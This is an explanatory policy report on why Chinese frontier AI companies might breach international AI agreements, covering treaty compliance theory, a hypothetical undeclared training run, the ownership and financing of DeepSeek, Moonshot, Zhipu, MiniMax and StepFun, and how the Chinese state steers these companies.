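# Commercial and State Motives of China's Frontier AI Developers

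## What is the difference between breaking an AI agreement for profit and for security?

China's frontier AI developers are the Chinese companies that train general-purpose AI models (systems that write, program and reason across many subjects) at or near the highest capability available at the time. Four of them are internet platforms with large older businesses: Alibaba (online retail and cloud computing), Baidu (web search), Tencent (the messaging app WeChat) and ByteDance (the video apps Douyin and TikTok). The younger companies, which depend mainly on their models, are Zhipu, a Tsinghua University spin-off that operates abroad as Z.ai; DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou; Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot; and two Shanghai firms, MiniMax and StepFun. The state holds stakes of widely varying size in some of these companies.

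Several government bodies influence China's frontier AI developers. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues national regulations and sets AI strategy. The Cyberspace Administration of China polices online content and vets chatbots before companies offer them to the public. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, while the National Development and Reform Commission, in effect the planning ministry, steers large investments such as data centres. The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. The Chinese Communist Party leads all of them. "Party-state" means the Party and these bodies together.

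Other governments have started to talk to Beijing about the dangers of advanced AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes a companion channel through which each side could warn the other of a dangerous incident. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November with their dispute over AI chips unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. As the press describes them, none of these arrangements limits what a company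 may train.

Restraint means not building, training or releasing an AI system when one could have done so. Defection means breaking an agreed limit while others keep to it. A treaty partner is a state that has made, or is considering, an AI agreement with China. If a Chinese company broke such an agreement, China's treaty partners would want to know why, because what stops one kind of violator may not stop another.

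### Two kinds of violator

A company that breaks an AI agreement for profit wants revenue or market share. A larger model than the agreement allows might win customers, so the company weighs the extra income against the chance and cost of getting caught. Fines work if they exceed the gain, and losing access to a market often hurts more. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes the case of oil tankers that discharged oil at sea. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime capped these discharges with little success, and ships released between three and thirty times the legal amount. Regulators then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks and a certificate, and ports could turn away or detain ships without them. One day of detention cost an operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine, and compliance became almost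 perfect.

Such a company also cares whether the same rule binds its competitors. Fisheries agreements failed for years partly because governments saw little point in pressing their own fishermen to obey rules that other countries' boats would probably ignore. Part of the remedy for a profit-driven breach of an AI agreement is therefore proof that American and European developers are accepting the same limits.

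A security-driven violator fears falling behind a rival state. A fine does little to deter a government that thinks its safety is at stake, and fining the company does little if the government quietly reimburses it. Verification, or evidence that the rival is keeping to the limit, might change the government's mind. So might reciprocity, the prospect that the rival will keep to the limit only as long as both sides do.

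The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which capped the size of warships, had too little of either. One historian whom Downs and colleagues quote writes that the Japanese broke the rules "seriously, systematically, and often clandestinely"; the cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. Two American aircraft carriers also came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. The Americans missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics kept them from responding firmly to the ones they knew about or suspected.

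States may put far more effort into hiding a breach than any company would. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars to evade detection, so it recommends safeguards that would make a prohibited training run take more than a hundred times as long. Those safeguards would be a heavy burden to impose because a company had under-reported to save money. But a treaty partner gains nothing by imposing a fine for a breach committed for security reasons.

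These are idealized types. A Chinese company may not fit just one, because the party-state can pressure all Chinese companies.

### Unwilling or unable

Motive is only half of the problem, because a government signs the agreement but a company trains the model. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described a leader as negotiating at two tables at once, one with foreign counterparts and the other with the domestic groups whose cooperation the deal needs. Putnam calls the domestic groups' acceptance "ratification", by which he means any formal or informal process that a country needs to endorse or carry out a deal. If trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has negotiated, ratification has failed, however parliament voted. A company that ignored a training limit its government had agreed to would be doing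 much the same as those unions.

None of this requires a democracy. Putnam's example is Japan in 1930, where officials read the constitution as giving the military a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty.

He then distinguishes two ways of breaking a promise. In voluntary defection, a government could keep its word but chooses not to because it gains by cheating. In involuntary defection, it cannot keep its word because ratification has failed at home. For instance, the Japanese prime minister Eisaku Satō promised President Nixon a concession on textiles but could not deliver it.

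Who decided to break an AI agreement and why they did it are separate questions, and a treaty partner needs an answer to both. In the simplest cases, a company breaks the agreement for profit against its government's will, or a government deliberately breaks it for security. But a government can also deliberately break an agreement for commercial reasons, as many did when they subsidised farmers in breach of trade rules. And part of a government, such as an army or an intelligence service, can break one for security reasons without the leadership's consent.

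Putnam also warned that outsiders may find it hard to tell the two kinds of defection apart, especially because a shrewd government may pass off a deliberate breach as a loss of control. But a government that uses this excuse too often will make its next promise less credible, because a leader's promises carry weight abroad when the leader has shown an ability to deliver at home.

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states seldom breach treaties deliberately. It attributes most apparent violations to unclear treaty language, governments that lack the means to do what they promised, and the time that large social changes take. The point about means bears directly on AI. A ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere concerns only states, and any state can refrain from testing. A treaty on sulphur emissions also formally binds only states, but it aims to change the conduct of power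 companies and drivers, which requires a government to build a domestic system of rules, inspectors and penalties. Rich governments fail at this too. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where one would expect export controls to be strongest. On this view, the right response to a breach is to help the state comply, through clearer rules, money, technical advice and more openness.

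Downs and colleagues replied that the good compliance record proves less than it seems to, because states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. The paper compares these states to school orchestras that lose their rehearsal time but make no more mistakes than before because they switch to easier pieces, which doesn't show that rehearsals are useless.

In a simple model of two states that agree to cut tariffs, a deeper cut raises the gain from cheating faster than the gain from the treaty, so a deeper treaty needs a longer punishment to deter cheating. In a worked example that starts from tariffs of 100 percent, two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent. Even a threat to abandon the treaty forever can sustain a cut of no more than about 37 percent.

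Neither side can settle the debate with statistics, and both more or less admit it. Chayes and Chayes call their belief that states tend to comply a working assumption, and Downs and colleagues offer their cases as counterexamples, not as typical ones. On AI, each side seems to be right about something different. An AI agreement would bind states in order to change what companies do, which is the structure that worries Chayes and Chayes. But a cap on training would be "deep" in the sense that Downs and colleagues use, because it would ask a government to give up something it badly wants. A duty to announce training runs would be much shallower, so if China kept to an announcement rule, that would be rather weak evidence that it would keep to a cap.

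### One unannounced training run

A hypothetical case shows why the motive for a violation matters. Many proposals for AI agreements rest on a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines as a quantity of computing above which a violation becomes possible. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require each state to report any training run above such a threshold before it starts, and to ban still larger runs by any entity in its jurisdiction. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that regulators were then converging on a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations (single arithmetic steps on a chip).

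Suppose China and the United States agree to notify each other before any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Chinese companies report to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which passes the notice to Washington. (Real notification would need the same two steps. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious AI incidents, and then a threshold for notifying each other.) Months later, a Chinese company releases a new model. Foreign analysts estimate that its training used three times the agreed threshold, and Washington received no notice.

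The partners would first have to rule out a misunderstanding. The company may have counted only the main training run and left out later fine-tuning, or trained partly on another model's outputs, when the agreement did not say whether these count. Clearer drafting would fix that. If the agreement is clear, four explanations remain.

**The company cheated its regulator.** It split the run among several data centres and told the ministry only that each part was a small job. Beijing meant to keep the agreement, so this is involuntary defection by China, and the company's motive is profit. The remedies are mostly domestic. China can fine the company more than it gained, suspend its licence, or use Belfield's main lever, which is to let only compliant companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. Treaty partners can add pressure by closing their own markets to the model, much as ports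 turned away uncertified tankers. They can also share what they know with the ministry and help it improve its inspections. Retaliating against the Chinese state would punish a government that also wants the agreement kept.

**The regulator looked away.** Officials suspected the training run was too large and chose not to ask, perhaps because a city government wanted the tax revenue or a ministry wanted a national champion. The motive is still commercial, but a shortage of inspectors did not cause the breach, so technical help would be wasted. Downs and colleagues found the same pattern in trade, where governments gave way to domestic industries that wanted protection. The treaty partners have to penalize the state itself for looking away, for instance by making China's chip imports depend on an outside audit of the regulator. They should also show that they police their own companies, since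 a regulator has little reason to be strict with Alibaba if it believes that Washington is lenient with OpenAI.

Officials may encourage a company to break an agreement without ordering it to, for example by offering cheap computing time and letting the company understand that no one will check the paperwork. Governments have used private companies in this way before. World trade rules forbade the United States to put quotas on imports, so in the Nixon years, as Chayes and Chayes recount, American trade lawyers devised an arrangement under which Japanese steelmakers "voluntarily" limited their sales. No government had imposed a quota, and whether anyone had broken the rules was open to argument. An AI agreement can close some of this loophole by making each state responsible for every run in its territory, whether or not it knew of the run. It would also need checks that do not rely on the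 government's word. The motive could be commercial, strategic or both, so a sensible response would combine penalties on the company with a demand for closer verification of the state.

**Officials ordered it.** The leadership decided that China could not risk falling behind and told the company to train in secret. This is voluntary defection, and in the simplest case its motive is security. Fining the company achieves nothing. The partners can demand inspections and suspend their own duty to notify until China resumes its reports. A government also faces a stronger response when it breaks a treaty than when it does the same thing without one. Chayes and Chayes note that a Soviet missile defence system would have brought a limited American response if no treaty had banned it, but hostility in all areas if it broke the treaty. Putnam insists that central decision-makers often disagree, and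 the order may have come from the Ministry of State Security or the armed forces without the knowledge of the diplomats who negotiated the deal. The breach would still be for security, but the top leadership might itself want to correct it.

All four explanations look the same from Washington at first, since each involves a model, an estimate and a missing notice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists how to establish whether a company's breach has government backing as an open problem. As a partial answer, it suggests obliging host governments to report violations on their own territory, since they should notice them sooner than any international inspector. If Beijing reported the run itself, promptly and with details, the first explanation would become much more likely. Silence would be harder to interpret, because a regulator fooled by the company might also keep quiet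 out of embarrassment.

The partners also could not simply check the facts themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, no existing regulatory regime had an independent technical way to confirm that companies had disclosed their training runs or reported the computing accurately. The partners would therefore have to start with steps that make sense under all four explanations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes an escalating series of such steps: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the computing cluster and, finally, partial penalties.

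## Who owns and finances China's frontier AI developers?

A company's ownership is an obvious clue to its motive. Washington would suspect an order from officials if the state owned the company behind the unannounced training run, and a scheme for profit if private investors owned it. Analysts can check ownership in China's public corporate registry, but a person can "own" a Chinese AI company in several senses at once, and their share can differ widely from one sense to another.

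In April 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, raised the stake registered in his own name from 1 percent to 34 percent, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*. A partnership held the other 66 percent. Liang also owned most of the partnership, which brought his total stake to 84.29 percent, and he had 100 percent of the votes.

The 34 percent is his registered shareholding. The 84.29 percent is his look-through ownership, which analysts calculate by following each shareholder back to its ultimate owners and multiplying the stakes along the way. If a city owns a quarter of a fund, and the fund owns 10 percent of a company, the city's look-through stake is 2.5 percent. This usually approximates the city's economic interest, which is its share of the profits, or of the price if someone buys the company. The two can differ if a contract passes the profits to someone who is not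 on the shareholder register. The city would normally have no votes in the company, because the fund's manager casts them.

### Two layers

The most detailed recent figures come from WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026). WireScreen used Chinese corporate filings to trace the shareholders of five young developers to their ultimate owners as of 6 August 2026.

Most of these companies started with two layers. The upper layer is a holding company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands, with a Hong Kong company beneath it. Venture investors put their money into the holding company, which is also the company that lists if the group goes public. The lower layer is the mainland operating company, which has the staff, licences and revenue. In many Chinese technology groups, contracts rather than shares link the two layers, because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses. A founder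 may then own nearly all of the mainland company on paper while most of its profits belong to the investors abroad.

The Chinese registry covers only the mainland company, so WireScreen's percentages do too, except for MiniMax, whose parent is listed and publishes its shareholders. At Moonshot, WireScreen lists the founder with 51.8 percent and government bodies with 18.1 percent. Press reports have put Alibaba's stake at anything from the mid-teens to 36 percent, and neither company has confirmed these figures. At 36 percent, the three stakes would add up to about 106 percent, so either that report is wrong or Alibaba holds much of its stake in the offshore company, while WireScreen's percentages are shares of the mainland one.

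Offshore holding structures are also disappearing. StepFun dismantled its own in April 2026 under pressure from Chinese regulators, and Moonshot is reportedly considering doing the same before a Hong Kong listing. Zhipu is already listed as a company incorporated in China. This shift probably reduces foreign governments' leverage, since they can more easily put pressure on a Cayman company with foreign shareholders than on a mainland one.

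| Company | Founder's position | Government bodies | Platform investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng: 81.6% economic interest | 0.28%, with votes | Tencent |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin: 51.8% of the Beijing company | 18.1%, through funds | Tencent, Alibaba |
| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together: 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% for Tsinghua University | Tencent, Ant, Meituan, Alibaba |
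| MiniMax | Yan Junjie: 22.7% of shares, 72.1% of votes at listing | No figure | Alibaba (12.6%), Tencent |
| StepFun | 99% on a register from before April 2026 | Shanghai state funds, no percentages yet | Tencent |

The table gives WireScreen's account as of August, except for Alibaba's investment in Zhipu, which comes from The Wire China. The DeepSeek row is out of date.

### DeepSeek's money

DeepSeek took no outside capital for its first three years. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that Liang co-founded, paid for everything from its own balance sheet (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). In early April 2026, the press reported that DeepSeek wanted $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion. About a month later, the reported figures were $3 billion to $4 billion at a valuation of up to $50 billion.

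It also looked as if the state would be the main investor. In May, Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026), drawing on several news agencies and newspapers, named the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund as the lead. It also listed the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the state's chip fund, as a participant. Other reports named the chip fund as the lead. The two are easy to confuse because the chip fund's third phase supplied the AI fund's initial capital of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion).

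DeepSeek's founder, Liang, was the biggest contributor to its funding round, which closed in June at roughly 50 billion yuan. He put in about 20 billion (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). Tencent put in 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The state AI fund invested only about $150 million, far less than it had earlier planned, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (Mint, *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*). It is unclear whether Liang refused a larger state stake or the fund lost interest.

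Under the deal's unusual terms, investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, not directly into DeepSeek. They got no votes and could not sell for five years. HK01's *美媒：DeepSeek完成首輪逾¥500億融資 特殊架構保梁文鋒控權* adds that they received financial information and a preferential right to invest again, and that DeepSeek checked the identity of the people behind each fund. The national AI fund was the only exception. According to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, it bought its shares directly, kept its votes and could sell at any time.

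All of this came from anonymous sources, and Reuters could not verify it at the time, but public records have since confirmed part of it. In July the registry listed the AI fund as a direct shareholder with about 0.28 percent, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The other outside investors were listed only indirectly, through a partnership. A day later a luggage maker, Anhui Korrun, told its stock exchange that a fund it had invested in had paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265 percent of DeepSeek. That implies a valuation of 351 billion yuan, as AsiaOne reported. According to Chinese reports, the AI fund invested about 980 million yuan, which at that valuation would buy the 0.28 percent shown in the registry.

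A second round started within weeks. DeepSeek first sought 50 billion yuan, then raised the target twice as investor demand grew, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026). The round raised about 105.5 billion yuan, or nearly $16 billion, and valued the company at 615.5 billion yuan. The details became public in October, and the registry recorded the new shareholders on 17 November. Tencent and CATL each invested another 10 billion yuan. The state-owned phone company China Mobile and the state-controlled broker CITIC Securities joined with 8 billion yuan each.

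These investors got no votes either. They hold their stakes through a new partnership that owns 17.265 percent of DeepSeek, and Liang owns 99 percent of the company that manages the partnership. According to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, that company's own stake in the partnership shrank from 83.33 percent to 0.0001 percent as the new money came in, but it still runs the partnership. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) reported from registry filings that Liang's share of DeepSeek's economic value fell from 81.65 percent to 67.4 percent. His voting control hardly changed. If the reported terms are right, he or his companies cast every vote except the AI fund's.

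Reports of the second round drew attention to the state's share of the money. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek第2輪千億融資 騰訊寧王領跑 引30家投資人入場*, relaying The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, said that investors with state backgrounds had supplied 27 percent of it, up from 2 percent in the first round. The Information had obtained details of the deal, and the public record bears it out fairly well. For the first round, the AI fund's 980 million yuan out of 51 billion comes to 1.9 percent. For the second, 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, took each investor's share of the partnership from the registry:

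- China Mobile: 7.65 percent
- CITIC Securities: 7.65 percent
- a fund linked to the state insurer China Life: 4.78 percent
- China Telecom: 2.87 percent
- two vehicles of the state investment bank CICC: 1.91 percent together

These add up to 24.9 percent, or 26.5 percent with the fund linked to SMIC, a chipmaker whose big shareholders include the state. The reported rise is therefore real, though its exact size depends on how one classifies a few funds.

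But 27 percent of the money is a long way from 27 percent of the company, because the whole partnership owns only a sixth of it:

27% × 17.265% ≈ 4.7% of DeepSeek

The AI fund's direct stake adds a little. If the fund bought nothing more, the new shares diluted its stake from 0.28 to about 0.23 percent. Some of the private funds in the round may also have state money in them, so just under 5 percent is a minimum. Of that 5 percent, only the AI fund's shares carry votes, and they are too few to outvote anyone.

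Neither state-owned nor private investors had much say over the terms. 杨 reports that some asked for better conditions through their fund managers and were told the terms were not negotiable. One state investor stayed out because its rules prohibited this kind of investment structure. DeepSeek also turned down at least one investor that several fund managers wanted to bring in.

More will become public if DeepSeek lists in Shanghai, which it hopes to do in 2027, because its prospectus would have to disclose who can vote and on what. The figures may also change before then. IT之家's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026) reported that the registry recorded another change of investors on 24 November.

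### Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun

Moonshot's Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders: a Tencent vehicle, the founder Yang Zhilin, and various funds, partnerships and individuals. None is a government body. WireScreen traced the funds back to their investors and found eighteen government bodies that indirectly hold a combined 18.1 percent. The National Council for Social Security Fund, which invests China's pension reserves, has the largest stake, at 7.4 percent. Shenzhen's finance bureau has 2.7 percent, the State Council agency that holds the central government's companies has 1.3 percent, and the city of Yangzhou has 1 percent. The smallest stake, 0.1 percent, belongs to a district asset office.

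WireScreen lists other categories separately. State enterprises hold 4.5 percent, guidance funds 3.6 percent and state-linked insurers 1.8 percent. Adding these to the 18.1 percent would put the state's share of Moonshot at 28 percent, but WireScreen does not do so, presumably to avoid counting the same money twice.

The 18.1 percent is decent evidence that public bodies will profit if Moonshot does well, but weak evidence that any of them can tell Moonshot what to train. About two fifths of it belongs to a pension fund, whose job is to earn a return. Yangzhou's 1 percent gives the city no direct say in Moonshot's decisions, because it is held through at least one fund that somebody else may manage.

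Zhipu's ownership is easier to establish because the prospectus for its January 2026 Hong Kong listing gives the numbers. Government bodies own 4.9 percent, Tsinghua University owns 3.5 percent, and eight shareholders who have agreed to act together control 30.2 percent. Zhipu has nonetheless taken state money openly. In March 2025 it raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors that included a fund of the state-backed Hangzhou City Investment Group. A few months earlier, it had raised 3 billion yuan in a round that included a state-backed investor in Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district. Zhipu said the Hangzhou money would help it serve businesses in Zhejiang, the province around Hangzhou, and the wider Yangtze delta, according to HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI" chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*. That roughly fits what a city hopes to get from such an investment, namely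 customers, jobs and a reputation as an AI hub, so the state's aim here is local and mostly economic.

MiniMax gives some shares more votes than others. Vehicles of its founder, Yan Junjie, had 72.1 percent of the votes when the company listed in January 2026. After a sale of new shares in July, they held 22.7 percent of the shares. Hong Kong allows a founder's special shares to carry up to ten votes each, and at that ratio that stake would carry about three quarters of the votes. Alibaba, the largest outside shareholder with 12.6 percent, cannot outvote Yan even if every other investor sides with it.

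StepFun's ownership is the hardest to determine. The register that WireScreen holds shows a 99 percent stake, but it dates from before the company dismantled its offshore structure and is a poor guide to who owns StepFun now. Shanghai state vehicles, China Life and Pudong Venture Capital joined its funding round in January 2026.

### Platforms that finance their rivals

Tencent has invested in all five of these companies, directly or through investment vehicles, and Alibaba has invested in three. Both train frontier models of their own, so they are funding competitors. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang points out in The Wire China that they gain more than a possible profit. Alibaba has reportedly delivered some of its investment as credits for its own cloud service, which ties the start-up receiving them to Alibaba's data centres. American companies such as Microsoft and Google do much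 the same.

Tencent's investment in DeepSeek also shows how look-through ownership can mislead. WireScreen's records attribute 1.7 percent of DeepSeek to Pony Ma and 1.0 percent to Xu Chenye, both founders of Tencent, and WireScreen takes this as a sign that the two are personally exposed to the company. But these stakes may belong to Tencent itself. Its 10 billion yuan in the June round would have bought about 2.8 percent of DeepSeek, close to the founders' combined 2.7 percent. Chinese internet groups often register mainland subsidiaries in the names of their founders, who hold the shares on the group's behalf. If Tencent invested through such a subsidiary, WireScreen's software would have attributed its stake to the founders.

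The platforms have mostly private owners, many of them foreign. Tencent's largest shareholder is Prosus, an investment group that South Africa's Naspers controls. TikTok's chief executive told the US Congress in 2023 that global institutional investors owned about 60 percent of ByteDance, its founders 20 percent and its employees 20 percent. At Alibaba, a partnership of senior managers can nominate a majority of the board, though its members own only a small part of the company.

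### Where state money comes from

Some of the state money in these companies comes from guidance funds, which are government-sponsored funds that invest public money in industries the state wants to build. The national AI fund is one example, and the Hangzhou city fund that invested in Zhipu works similarly. State-owned companies such as China Mobile also invest, as do public bodies that place their money with private fund managers. A pension fund owns part of Moonshot through such a manager.

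Public money has come to dominate Chinese venture capital as foreign investors and rich Chinese families have withdrawn. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the money promised to funds in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021, based on commitments tracked by the data provider Zerone. Chen also reports that in July 2026 Xi Jinping urged financial firms to back young, small companies developing science-based technology and to be patient about returns.

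If nine tenths of the money going into Chinese funds is state-affiliated, nearly any start-up that raises money from them, in any industry, will have government bodies somewhere behind its investors. A figure like Moonshot's 18.1 percent therefore doesn't by itself show that the state has a special interest in the company. That would take evidence that the state holds a larger stake than is typical in similar companies, or that a fund was instructed to pick the company.

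The national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek comes closer to that. Zhang argues that the state invests much like a large platform, to keep the companies around it working on compatible products. On this view, the fund wants DeepSeek to adapt its models to Chinese chips so that developers who use DeepSeek also buy Chinese hardware. Others in the debate she describes see waste and point to the corruption that plagued the earlier chip funds.

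The timing suggests that the fund's shares do little to explain DeepSeek's cooperation. DeepSeek reportedly adapted its V4 models, released in April 2026, to Huawei's chips, and the fund did not invest until June. Cooperating may have made DeepSeek more attractive to the fund, but the investment could have influenced that decision only if DeepSeek was already hoping for state money. DeepSeek also had a commercial reason to work with Huawei, since American export controls limit its access to the best foreign chips.

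### One percent and a board seat

Special management shares, also called golden shares, give a state body a stake of about 1 percent in a company's subsidiary, usually one that holds licences for news or video, and the right to a board seat or a veto.

The best-known case of a small state stake is ByteDance. In April 2021 a company owned by three state entities, one of them a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration, took 1 percent of ByteDance's main subsidiary in mainland China and the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance says that Chinese law requires this for its licences and that the stake does not affect its business abroad. In January 2023 an investment vehicle of the same fund took 1 percent of a Guangzhou subsidiary in Alibaba's media business.

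These stakes are economically negligible, and look-through calculations reduce them to almost nothing. The board seat at ByteDance's subsidiary probably gives officials more insight into the company than eighteen public bodies get from their combined 18.1 percent of Moonshot. But the director's power depends on what the subsidiary does. A director of a company that runs a video app can oversee the app's content but has no formal power over a model that a sister company trains, though people there may well listen to him.

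Like a special management share, the AI fund's stake in DeepSeek is tiny and direct and carries votes. But the reported terms include no board seat or veto, and without one of those the votes are close to symbolic.

### Why ownership does not settle control

In *Beyond Ownership* (2015), the law professors Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argue that the Chinese state has less control over the companies it owns, and more control over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest. The agency that formally owns the large central state companies is a weak shareholder, partly because the Party chooses their top executives. Large private companies do well by staying close to officials. They often have the same subsidies, market dominance and policy tasks as state-owned companies, and officials can press them through licences and informal instructions even when the state owns no shares. Milhaupt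 and Zheng conclude that companies' capture of the state explains Chinese capitalism better than the state's ownership of companies does.

DeepSeek's second round fits the claim about weak state owners well. China Mobile belongs to the central government, yet it paid 8 billion yuan for a non-voting stake on terms that a private founder set. State investors supplied 27 percent of the money, which on its own would suggest that they had more influence. The claim about private companies is harder to test with ownership records, because it concerns influence that those records don't show.

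Ownership still shows who would lose money if a company violated a treaty. If a foreign market shut out DeepSeek's models and the company lost value, about two thirds of the loss would fall on Liang, who also makes the decisions. That would strongly deter him if he cares about money. At Moonshot, part of the loss would fall on China's pension reserves and several city governments, which might then have a reason to press the company to comply, or to press Beijing to protect it.

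Ownership can't sort companies into private ones that cheat for profit and state ones that follow orders. An agreement that bound only "state-owned" developers would probably miss all five of these companies, even though public money has gone into at least four of them. The draft treaty on superintelligence avoids this problem by holding each state responsible for every entity in its jurisdiction.

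## How does the party-state steer companies it does not own?

The state's shares give it little say in DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, but officials can still influence a company by offering it money, computing power and customers, by withholding permission, or by giving orders. Which of these they used matters to a treaty partner. A company that follows a policy for profit will probably stop once the policy stops being profitable, while one that follows an order has less choice, so a complaint about its conduct should go to whoever gave the order.

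### National plans

The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, published in July 2017, called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Plans like this put more pressure on officials than on companies, because ministries and provinces have to show how they are carrying them out, while companies can legally ignore them.

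In November 2017 the science ministry recruited four companies for the plan and gave each a field: self-driving cars for Baidu, medical imaging for Tencent, "city brain" systems for Alibaba's cloud business, and speech for the voice-recognition company iFlytek. The press called them the "national team". By 2019 the team had fifteen members, according to the law scholars Cheng and Lim in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (2025). In return for leading their fields, the companies got state investment, easier approvals and partnerships.

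Membership doesn't seem to constrain a company much. SenseTime, which the ministry assigned to computer vision in 2018, shifted towards generative AI and car systems in 2023. Its revenue fell 10.6 percent that year because it earned less from smart-city projects and some public customers had not paid. Companies can also reach the frontier without being members. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are on the list, but ByteDance, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun are not, and most of the younger companies did not exist in 2019.

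In August 2025 the State Council issued a guideline for its "AI Plus" initiative, which promotes the use of AI in science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The guideline's target is for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee adopted proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) that call for combining AI with industry, culture, welfare and social governance, and for taking the lead in industrial applications. The proposals also call for breakthroughs in AI theory and core technology. However, the "extraordinary measures" they promise are for a list of bottleneck technologies that includes chips and basic software but does not name AI models.

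These plans bring developers customers by giving hospitals, factories and city governments a reason to buy AI. Neither document specifies which models companies should train.

### Subsidies, vouchers and contracts

Most of the direct financial support comes from provinces and cities. Shenzhen has set aside up to 500 million yuan (about $69 million) a year for developing and training AI models, up to 100 million for the use of models, and another 100 million for applying AI in priority industries. Beijing and Shanghai issued their own support measures for large models in 2023.

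Guizhou, a poor province in the south-west, attracts data centres with cheap electricity, a cool climate and favourable terms for land. Tencent and Alibaba Cloud have built there. The province also issues computing vouchers that cover part of a company's cost of renting processing time.

Cheng and Lim regard this support as a form of regulation because officials use it to steer companies towards national goals without forbidding anything. A company that takes the money has to meet its conditions, but it can also decline. How much the money matters depends on the company's size. A subsidy might persuade a start-up with a few dozen employees to move to another city, but it would make little difference to DeepSeek, which raised 105.5 billion yuan in its second funding round. Shenzhen's whole annual budget for training models is less than half a percent of that amount.

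Government contracts impose tighter conditions. In 2022 Shanghai's Songjiang district invited bids for an office-management system that had to process 96 video streams at once, compare 160 faces per second and recognise faces and vehicles with at least 99 percent accuracy. Companies that break a contract can face heavy penalties. Under its cloud contract with the Sichuan provincial government, Huawei must pay 20 percent of the contract's value for some breaches and 30 percent for others. But companies can choose not to bid, so taking on these conditions is still a commercial decision.

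The risk is dependence. As SenseTime found, a company that builds its business around public customers suffers when their budgets shrink.

### Registration before release

Regulators have much firmer control over what a company releases to the Chinese public. Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, covers services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". In practice, this includes almost any public chatbot. The provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, which examines the application before launch.

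A February 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer, so a chatbot that refuses everything would fail.

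The administration uses this power routinely. It said that 302 services had registered by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. A developer cannot lawfully offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China without this registration.

China's broad content rules include a requirement to "adhere to core socialist values" and a ban on content that "incites subversion of state power" (Wang 2026, *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*). Wang writes that, in practice, developers have to keep politically sensitive material out of training data and filter model outputs. An amended Cybersecurity Law has also carried higher penalties since January 2026.

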